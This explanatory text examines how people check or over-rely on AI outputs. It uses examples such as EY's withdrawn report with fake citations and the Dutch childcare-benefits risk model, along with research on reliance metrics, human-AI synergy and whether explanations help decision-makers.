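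People who took the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. They had chosen to ask for the advice or rely on it, so they may have been less careful to begin with. The evidence on confidence is stronger because, in a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves, even though they could not edit the prompt and so could not draw further arguments from the model.

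People often check their work because they are in doubt, so advice that makes them more confident in it may remove their reason to look again. At Urbanside, by contrast, the AI's opinion left radiologists less certain. But they had already formed a view that it could contradict, whereas the participants planning events could read the advice before they started writing. Newer models probably leave out fewer steps than GPT-4, but the researchers made these omissions by hand, so the study is much more about how people read such advice than about how good GPT-4 was.

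### EY's withdrawn report

In 2026 the consulting firm EY withdrew *Points of Attack* (2025), a report by its Canadian business on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. The report credits three of the firm's cybersecurity leaders, two of them partners. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, by GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting false citations, found that almost all the web addresses in the report's table of sources were broken or fake, and that more than half of the titles matched no real source. One was a nonexistent McKinsey report, which GPTZero traced to a post that had cited it six months earlier on a financial technology site.

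A reader could find some of the errors using only the document itself. The executive summary values all loyalty points at more than $200 billion and says 30–50% of them are unredeemed. A few pages later, $200 billion is the value of the unredeemed points alone. If at most half of all points are unredeemed, the total would have to be at least $400 billion. The summary also describes an 89% rise in loyalty fraud "since 2019", but a later page gives 89% as the rise from 2018 to 2019.

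EY said it was "reviewing the circumstances" of the publication and that the study was not connected to work for any client, according to a news report republished by the trade body BIIA. That statement does not explain who checked the report or how. Any review that took place missed faults that a reader could have found by opening the links and comparing two pages. Neither check required knowing how a language model works, so the model's opacity explains little here. It is more likely that the faults were missed because the text looked finished, checking dozens of references is dull, and each person involved could assume that somebody else had done it.

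The report is dated July 2025, and its errors were discovered only because GPTZero had begun automatically scanning consulting firms' publications. By then, a Canberra Times article citing the report had run in more than 60 Australian newspapers, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated the report's claims. A reader who trusts a report because a large firm published it is also accepting an unchecked output, without knowing that AI may have written it.

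Other large firms have had similar trouble. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte's Australian firm partly refunded the government for a 237-page study that cited nonexistent papers and a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, and maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes such errors in marketing reports for PwC's partners in the Middle East. These are the cases that outsiders caught, so they don't show how often such firms check their drafts properly.

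### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

EY's reviewers could have checked the report if they had tried, but officials at the Dutch tax authority had much less information. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to choose which claims for childcare benefits to examine. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each claim a risk score, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand without any information about why the model had scored them as high-risk. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that could raise a score.

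An official who knows that the system has flagged a family, but not why, can look for something wrong in the file but cannot check whether the flag had any basis. She might then take any irregularity she finds as proof that the model was right, even if unflagged files contain just as many. Many parents could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong either.

*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a report by a Dutch parliamentary committee, describes an all-or-nothing practice in which the tax authority could reclaim a whole year's benefits over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Tens of thousands of families were affected, many ended up in serious debt, and the government resigned in January 2021.

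The model caused only part of this. The authority also investigated parents in groups because they used a particular childminding agency, and the harsh repayment rule, which the courts upheld for years, would have ruined families however officials had selected them. The inquiries do not show how often an official would have cleared a flagged family if she had known the reasons for the score. They do show that an organisation can have a person review a model's output before acting on it without giving her the means to challenge that output.

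### When the AI is called an employee

Some companies now present AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks as well as produce text) as staff, with names and job titles. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. One example in the paper is an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to orders and recommends payment but needs a manager's approval to release the money.

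Wiles and colleagues tested whether a draft's stated source affects how managers review it. They gave each manager 20 minutes to review five budget documents or job descriptions containing deliberate errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents. A third were told they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, a third that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. Among the 813 managers analysed, the stated source made no significant difference to any main outcome.

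Managers whose own organisations had AI agents on their organisation charts did review drafts less accurately when they thought an AI employee, rather than a tool, had written them. Their accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many errors they found with how many of their flags were right, was 0.44 for the tool and about 0.07 (16%) lower for the AI employee. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Their reviews did not get worse when they thought the author was human, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

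Wiles, interviewed in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), compared an AI tool to a spreadsheet. A person who finds a mistake in her spreadsheet thinks she made it, but if she starts calling the spreadsheet Steve, she may come to think Steve made it. When managers hand responsibility to an AI employee, nobody is accountable, because a company cannot discipline software as it can a person.

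The same managers were also more likely to ask for an additional review, by about 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. Wiles interprets this as managers passing the job on. But the experiment paid managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught more, so managers who knew they had reviewed badly had good reason to ask. In a comparison group that could request a further review for free, 98% did so, which suggests that almost everyone who would rather not make the final decision will ask for a second check if it is free.

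These results need confirmation. If 23% of the managers in the experiment also came from organisations with AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had only about 190 people, split among three labels. Such organisations also differ from others in size, industry and enthusiasm for AI, although Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

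### When is it reasonable not to check?

Accepting an output unchecked is often sensible, and not only because checking takes time. A check can also lead a person to reject an output that was right. Call the chance of that f. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, checking improves decisions only when

e · d > (1 − e) · f.

Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and a recruiter who checks it catches half of its errors. Her checking lowers overall accuracy if she also rejects more than about 9% of its correct recommendations, even ignoring the time she spends. Many people could not stay below that limit on a task they get right 72% of the time when working alone.

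The argument for not checking holds only if someone has recently measured the error rate, e, on similar cases. An average can hide a much higher error rate for one group of people, and a model that makes the same mistake on every file of a certain kind can do great damage before anyone notices. The loss from an error also has to be small or easy to reverse, and it should fall mainly on those who chose not to check. A clumsy sentence in an email tidied by a chatbot meets those conditions. The Dutch claims did not, because the families bore the loss. Checking EY's citations was worthwhile even if the model rarely invented a source, because opening a link takes seconds and shows whether the page exists.

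People can also check selectively. Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the AI's mistakes were on close calls, so they could have accepted its clear verdicts and concentrated on the borderline ones. The credit officer could likewise concentrate on scores near the bank's threshold, if she knew where it was. She would still need to examine a random sample of the rest to find out whether the system has started making errors where nobody expects them. She also needs the practice, because without it she may lose the ability to recognise an error.

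If a bank concludes that its officer should accept nearly every score, it has little reason to have her sign each file. It could openly automate the clear cases and pay her to investigate a sample. By keeping the signature, the bank gives customers and regulators the impression that someone has checked each decision.

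## How can an organisation tell whether people rely on AI appropriately?

A bank that has a credit officer sign every file can test whether her review improves the decisions. In the standard test, the officer reads a file and records her decision before she sees the AI's recommendation. She then sees the recommendation and records a final decision. When the bank later learns whether each business repaid, it can check her first decision, the AI's recommendation and her final decision against that outcome.

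Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the results to calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the files where her first decision was wrong and the AI was right, the share on which she switched to the AI's recommendation.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the files where her first decision was right and the AI was wrong, the share on which she kept her decision.

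An officer who always ignores the AI scores 0% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance, and one who always accepts its output scores the reverse. Both rates leave out files on which the officer's initial decision matched the AI's output. If both were "approve" and the officer then approves, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgement.

Suppose two branches of the bank, East and West, each run the test on 1,000 files. At both branches, the officers' first decisions are right on 800 files and the AI is right on 850. Officers never change a decision that the AI agrees with. East's officers have a relative AI reliance of 60% and a relative self-reliance of 70%. At West, both rates are 40%.

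| | Files | Final decision right at East | Final decision right at West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer and AI both right | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Only the officer right | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Neither right | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 800 |

East's officers make more correct decisions with the AI than either would alone. West's officers get 800 decisions right with or without the AI, and the bank would get 50 more right there by automating. A manager who looked only at the override rate would not see this difference, because both branches override the AI 130 times, or 13% of the time. East's officers are wrong to reject the AI's advice in 60 of those cases and right in 70, while West's are wrong in 90 and right in 40.

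Schemmer and colleagues ran the test with people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The 100 participants who received advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although its usual accuracy was 86%, so the fall in accuracy does not predict what would happen in ordinary use. That choice affects the two reliance rates less, because each is calculated from only one kind of disagreement between the person and the AI.

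### Measures that miss the difference

Many studies report simpler figures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form. Eight of them also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure would distinguish the two branches. At each branch, officers end up agreeing with the AI on 870 files and switch to its answer in 120 of their 250 initial disagreements, or 48%.

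Ten of the 22 experiments used an older approach, which counts how often people's final decisions match right advice and depart from wrong advice. This approach is easier to use because it does not require a first decision. But it makes the two branches look similar, with East's officers following 93% of the AI's right recommendations and West's following 89%, when most of those recommendations only confirmed what the officer already thought.

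Asking people how much they rely on the AI does not solve the problem either. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI did agree with it more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even an officer who knows how often she follows the AI may not know whether she follows it on the files where she should.

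The two-step test needs many files because only disagreements count. With the bank's mix of cases, an officer who works through 100 files will disagree with the AI on about 25, and she will be right and the AI wrong on only ten of those. If she keeps her decision on seven of the ten, her true relative self-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The bank will therefore have enough files to judge a branch or a new screen design long before it has enough to judge one officer.

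Published results are also a poor guide to what a bank should expect from its own staff. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

The results at West seem to call for contradictory remedies. Its officers do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But they also accept 60 of the 100 recommendations that they had good reason to reject, which suggests that they should follow it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often run into this contradiction. To resolve it, the paper measures how often a person follows the AI separately from how well she chooses when to follow it.

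Their baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. At the bank, that is the AI's score of 850. Their benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the file, the officer's first decision and the AI's recommendation, knows how reliable the officer and the AI are on files of that kind, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. If the available information were enough to resolve every disagreement correctly, this decision-maker would get 950 files right.

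Guo and colleagues then calculate what this rational decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real officers do. At each branch, they follow it in 120 of the 250 disagreements. She would follow it on 120 files where it is right and keep the officer's decision on the other 130, where the officer is right 100 times. Her total would be 700 + 120 + 100 = 920.

| | East | West |
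| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 950 | 950 |
| Best possible score when following the AI in 48% of disagreements | 920 | 920 |
| Actual score | 860 | 800 |
| *Reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely | 30 | 30 |
| *Discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong files | 60 | 120 |

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 100 files, to compare different experiments. If West's manager told the officers to trust the AI more, she could recover at most 30 of the 150 lost decisions unless they also became better at telling good advice from bad.

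An officer can rarely identify every case in which the AI is wrong. Suppose she and the AI disagree about many businesses that are identical in every observable respect, and the AI is right in 60% of these cases. A rational officer would follow the AI every time and be wrong in the other 40%. Those errors would all count as over-reliance under the older definition, but not under Guo and colleagues' definition, which is based on what she could have known. That makes the benchmark, the best result she could achieve with the information she had, hard to estimate. The bank would set it too high by treating every past case as unique, because every case can then be sorted perfectly in hindsight, and too low by grouping similar cases. Its estimate could also be too low because its records leave out what the officer learned by meeting the owner.

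Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, which also used fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding synergy, however well participants used the AI. In another, people answered questions from the US law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either the people or the AI alone, but captured only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI a little too often, but this accounted for little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

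The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. Those who predicted first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, though they were slightly worse at telling its good advice from its bad. Recording a first decision can therefore change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. If the bank's officers normally see "decline" as soon as they open a file, the test may make their reliance look more appropriate than it is. The bank could check by having some officers use the ordinary screen and comparing their final accuracy with that of officers who decide first.

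### When does a person add to a stronger AI?

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove conditions for human-AI synergy, assuming that nobody changes a decision on which the person and the AI agree. If the AI is more accurate than the person, there is synergy exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right, because each right override removes one of the AI's errors and each wrong one adds an error. East meets this condition because 70 of its 130 overrides were right, while West, with 40 of 130, does not. If the person is more accurate, more than half of her switches to the AI's answer must be improvements.

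An officer can stop meeting this condition without changing how she works. Suppose the bank installs a better model, which is right on 950 of East's 1,000 files. It is right on 190 files that the officers would get wrong on their own and wrong on 40 that they would get right. If the officers still accept its correct advice on 60% of the 190 files and keep their own correct decisions on 70% of the 40, they override the AI 104 times and are right in 28 of those cases. They get 902 files right, 42 more than with the old model but 48 fewer than the new model would get alone. To beat it while keeping 70% of their own correct decisions, they would have to accept its correct advice on more than 85% of the 190 files.

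Campagner and colleagues examined seven medical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below show the results of applying Schemmer and colleagues' formulas to the published counts.

| | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
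| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three, where the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four datasets, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by overriding an AI that was right in most of their disagreements. They switched to the AI's diagnosis at most 41% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but kept their own at least 85% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, who attribute the four failures to a "dominance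 trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it, but the counts suggest a different cause.

The colitis result shows that people can achieve synergy while rejecting most of the good advice they get, provided they seldom accept bad advice and already perform well on their own. The nine-point gain on spinal X-rays is the largest but comes from only 288 decisions. In that study, clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI had agreed with. These changes made 16 right answers wrong and corrected 10 wrong ones. The seven studies differ in too many ways to count as a controlled comparison, and five of them used a simulated AI.

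### Do people and AI usually do better together?

A much larger body of evidence shows the same split between cases where the person is stronger and cases where the AI is stronger. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to compare results on different scales.

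People with AI did considerably better than people without it (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI:

| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks of choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
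| People stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Based on the loan files, another reason may be that a stronger AI is right in more of the disagreements, so people who override it as readily as before are wrong to do so more often.

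Summaries of the paper make the gain on creative tasks look more certain than it is. The gain comes from only 34 results and is not significantly different from zero, although it is significantly different from the loss on decision tasks.

The overall average is also a poor guide to any one organisation, because almost all the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish results more readily when they show AI helping people, so the 0.64 may be too high. Participants may also have had little chance to learn when the AI errs. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) explores this possibility by re-analysing the same studies.

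These experiments predate today's models, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of them used systems that sort cases into categories. The average effect may already have been changing, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But an update by Vaccaro's group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), again finds that people working with AI do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), though better than people alone (g = 0.53). The gain rests on 1,955 results and the loss on only 171, because few studies also tested the AI by itself. Without that test, a study cannot show that a person is making the AI's decisions worse.

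Someone working with a language model can reach an answer that neither had at the start, a benefit that the two reliance rates do not capture. In the loan example, the officer can only choose between two answers, so the 50 files on which officer and AI are both wrong stay wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) identifies this restriction as a feature of the usual research on reliance. In a conversation with a language model, the person can also supply a missing fact or spot a faulty step. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they did better than GPT-4o did alone, and they improved even on questions that it could not solve by itself. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, which leaves people fewer errors to catch.

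Drafted analysis often has no single right answer, and Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures of appropriate reliance for this kind of work. An organisation could have experts grade reports written by staff alone, by the AI alone and by both together, without telling them which is which. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised comparisons of these three arrangements, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

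### When nobody learns the right answer

The standard test depends on outcomes, but the bank never learns whether the loans it declines would have been repaid, just as an employer never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Both reliance rates are therefore incomplete. For example, if an officer follows the AI in declining a loan to a sound business, the bank has no way to count that decision as a mistake.

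The bank could estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar businesses it approved. But *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes that such corrections assume people saw nothing relevant that the model did not. If the officer approved one bakery and declined another with identical accounts because she had met both owners, the first bakery's repayments are weak evidence of whether the second would have repaid.

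*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes a way to find out whether the outputs help without knowing those missing outcomes. The bank randomly chooses which files show the AI's recommendation, and the officer still makes every decision. Suppose it assigns 1,000 files to each group, with these results:

| | Without the AI's recommendation | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 640 |
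| Approved and defaulted | 70 | 50 |
| Declined | 300 | 310 |

Because the assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of businesses that would repay. Officers who saw the recommendation approved ten more of them, so they must have wrongly declined ten fewer. Both groups should also contain about the same number of businesses that would default. Officers with the recommendation approved 20 fewer of those, so they must have rightly declined 20 more. The recommendation therefore prevented about 30 wrong decisions per 1,000 files, although nobody knows which of the declined businesses would have repaid. (A real bank would need more files than this to rule out chance.)

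The calculation fails if the recommendation affects repayment in some other way. An officer who sees a high risk score might approve the loan but charge more interest, which could itself cause a default. Recommendations on some files might also change how she judges the rest. The experiment cannot show exactly how well the AI would perform alone, because the AI would approve some businesses that officers declined.

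To calculate the two reliance rates, the bank needs at least some of the missing outcomes. It could approve a small random sample of the applications it would otherwise decline, mainly those near the threshold, where it expects to lose least. An employer could similarly give trial work to a few candidates whom both the recruiter and the tool had turned down. Mixing old files with known outcomes into the officer's queue is cheaper, but it covers only businesses that somebody once approved. In medicine, where nobody would withhold treatment to test a diagnosis, researchers often treat the consensus of several experts as the right answer. Those experts should not see the AI's output, but even then they may share the habits of the person they are checking.

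Organisations also often use an outcome they can measure in place of the one they care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that many common assumptions about such substitutes are unlikely to hold in practice. An employer might use a manager's rating after six months to judge whether a hiring tool chose well. If the manager knew the candidate's score, the score may have influenced the rating, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is. The employer can prevent this by hiding the scores from the managers who give the ratings.

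## Do explanations help decision-makers judge an output?

A bank that wants its credit officer to make better use of an output such as "decline, risk 0.31" can show her an explanation with it. Some models are simple enough for a person to read directly. For the others, developers usually apply a separate method to the finished model, such as changing its inputs and recording how the score changes. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods of this kind, only approximate how the model reached its result.

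| What the bank could show | Example for this business | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | Average applicant 0.18; district +0.06, low cash reserves +0.05, one main customer +0.04, ten years in business −0.02 | Why did the model give this score? |
| Counterfactual | With cash reserves of $40,000 instead of $30,000, the risk would be 0.29 and the result "approve" | What would have to be different for another result? |
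| Similar cases | Three past borrowers with similar accounts and scores near 0.31, one of whom defaulted | Which other businesses does the model treat like this one? |
| Confidence | Risk 0.31, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.44 | How sure is the model? |
| Sources | Turnover from last year's accounts, credit record from March | What information went into the score? |
| Known strengths and weaknesses | Right on 85% of all applications but only 70% of those from seasonal businesses | How often is the model right about businesses like this one? |

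The counterfactual shows that this application failed narrowly, which the officer could not tell from the word "decline". The list of sources lets her see that the turnover figure is a year old. The attribution shows that the district raised the score, so she can ask whether it should have. But nothing in the table shows whether this business would repay its loan, which is what she has to judge.

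### How much do explanations add to the prediction?

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. It compares people who saw an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who had no AI, and with people who saw only the prediction. It reports effects in Hedges' g, the scale Vaccaro and colleagues used.

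| AI with explanations, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI (4,589 participants) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI without explanations (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar cases only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the gain comes from the prediction. In an experiment on used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so 0.09 standard deviations would be only about one percentage point.

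Even that may overstate the benefit. When Haag graded the studies by their risk of bias, the added benefit from explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. Studies commonly failed to describe how the researchers had assigned people to groups. Without the high-risk studies, the estimate falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero. In the comparison with people who had no AI, the low-risk studies instead reported the larger gains.

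In the meta-analysis, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. This is only weak evidence that all types work equally well, because the intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. Haag suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on how well it fits the task. A counterfactual may help someone explore how to change a result but only slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. The meta-analysis measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether explanations save time or help people learn.

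*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. In the study, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes lacks its last panel. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but did not improve after the explanation, when it was 48.8%. Their confidence, rated on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

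### Learning which explanations to believe

Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out when an explanation has misled them. In the August 2026 version of *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Most participants worked through a few dozen cases in one session, and only 10 studies gave participants feedback on the right answers.

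When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

Feedback could make explanations useful by letting decision-makers learn how the risk varies with the reason given for a score. Suppose the bank trains its officer on 200 old loans with known outcomes, all of which the model scores at about 0.3. In half of them, low cash reserves are the main reason for the score, and about 30 of those 100 businesses defaulted, as the model estimated. In the other half, the main reason is the district, and only 15 defaulted. She can now treat a score of 0.31 based mainly on the district as a sign of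 much lower risk than 31%. If she had never seen the outcomes, both reasons would have seemed plausible, and she might have believed whichever fitted her own views.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. No study in the collection randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave it may differ from the others in other ways. The direction of the result did hold when Berger and colleagues allowed for each study characteristic that Vaccaro's group had considered. The positive estimate rests on 24 results from only four studies. Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that in one of those, by Bansal and colleagues, people with the AI also did better than either people or the AI alone when they saw only its answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed little to their success. The figure of −0.31 compares people using an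 explained AI with the better of the person or the AI alone, not with people using the same AI unexplained, so it does not mean that explanations did harm.

A bank would also struggle to give this kind of feedback in daily work, because a loan may take years to default and the bank never learns whether declined applicants would have repaid. Training on old files avoids the delay but doesn't supply the missing outcomes for declined applicants.

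### Making a check cheaper

An explanation can also help someone who gets no feedback, if it makes checking worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of catching an error. They argue that most explanations fail because reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage gains little from an explanation that takes as long to read as the passage.

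In five studies of whether explanations help people judge an AI's output, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw the route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

The highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance on small and medium mazes. It did on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because following a line is much easier than searching a maze that size. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit on medium mazes too, so the saving in effort apparently has to be large. In further studies, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow. A written list of turns, such as "left, up, right", takes more effort to follow than a highlighted line because the reader has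 to trace each turn on the maze. Over-reliance also fell when people were paid more for correct answers.

Over-reliance in these studies therefore varied with the effort required and the reward offered, both of which a bank can change. But the maze task is unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a fault anyone could see, such as a line through a wall. The reasons given for declining a loan rarely contain such an obvious fault.

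### Being able to verify the answer

A decision-maker can read a feature attribution and still not know whether the score is right. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that an accurate account of the model's reasoning usually doesn't make this possible. Explanations work best on problems where solutions are slow to find but quick to check, as with many problems in mathematics, and where the person checks an answer that the AI found.

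Even a poor AI can help if its explanations let people see when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine someone who correctly sorts 80% of images into a thousand categories. Her AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let her see when it is right. She accepts those answers and sorts the other images herself, so her expected accuracy rises from 80% to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld collected results on 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, including one on lending, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did not beat the better of the two alone. In five, including mazes and trivia questions, people could use the explanation to verify the answer, and together with the AI they did beat the better of the two. They also did so in the other three tasks, without verifiable explanations, but it is unclear whether the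 explanations contributed. These results closely fit the theory that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. However, they are a weak test of it, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already published.

On this theory, explanations are unlikely to help much with loan decisions, because whether a borrower defaults is only known later and depends partly on luck. A faulty recommendation may come with a plausible reason. For example, a recommendation to decline a loan may cite low cash reserves, which are a sensible concern, when the business is about to be paid for a large contract. A bad reason also does not prove that a recommendation is wrong. If the loan officer rejects a "decline" because it is based on the business's district, the business may still be a bad risk, and she has to assess it from the beginning.

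She can verify the information behind the score, such as the turnover figure. The bank could also show her the best evidence for and against approving the loan, side by side. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. Highlighting a route to one exit does little to show that it is the nearest, but showing the shortest routes to all three would let a person compare them.

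The chest radiologists at Urbanside could check each circle against the scan, although their tool gave no reasons. An output without an explanation can therefore be easier to verify than one with a long explanation, if it points to something the decision-maker can examine.

### Do the theories fit newer experiments?

Sometimes people benefit from information that neither makes a case easier to assess nor verifies the answer. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from details such as age, occupation and education whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's predictions were right in 80% of cases. The researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort cases into groups on which the AI did well or badly. Some participants saw how accurate the AI was for "similar individuals", while others saw its confidence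 in each prediction. Everyone learned after each case whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Both figures gave people a better estimate of the chance that a particular output was wrong, though neither could show what the person in question earned. People could then focus their doubts on the outputs most likely to be wrong. An overall accuracy rate, such as 80%, cannot help them do this because it is the same for every case.

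Such figures mislead when they are wrong. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a low figure and half with a high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either kind of figure followed the AI's errors less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. The second model was also only 66% accurate at predicting where the AI would err. The researchers recruited the people without AI in a separate batch, so the gain over that group is less certain than if they had assigned people at random.

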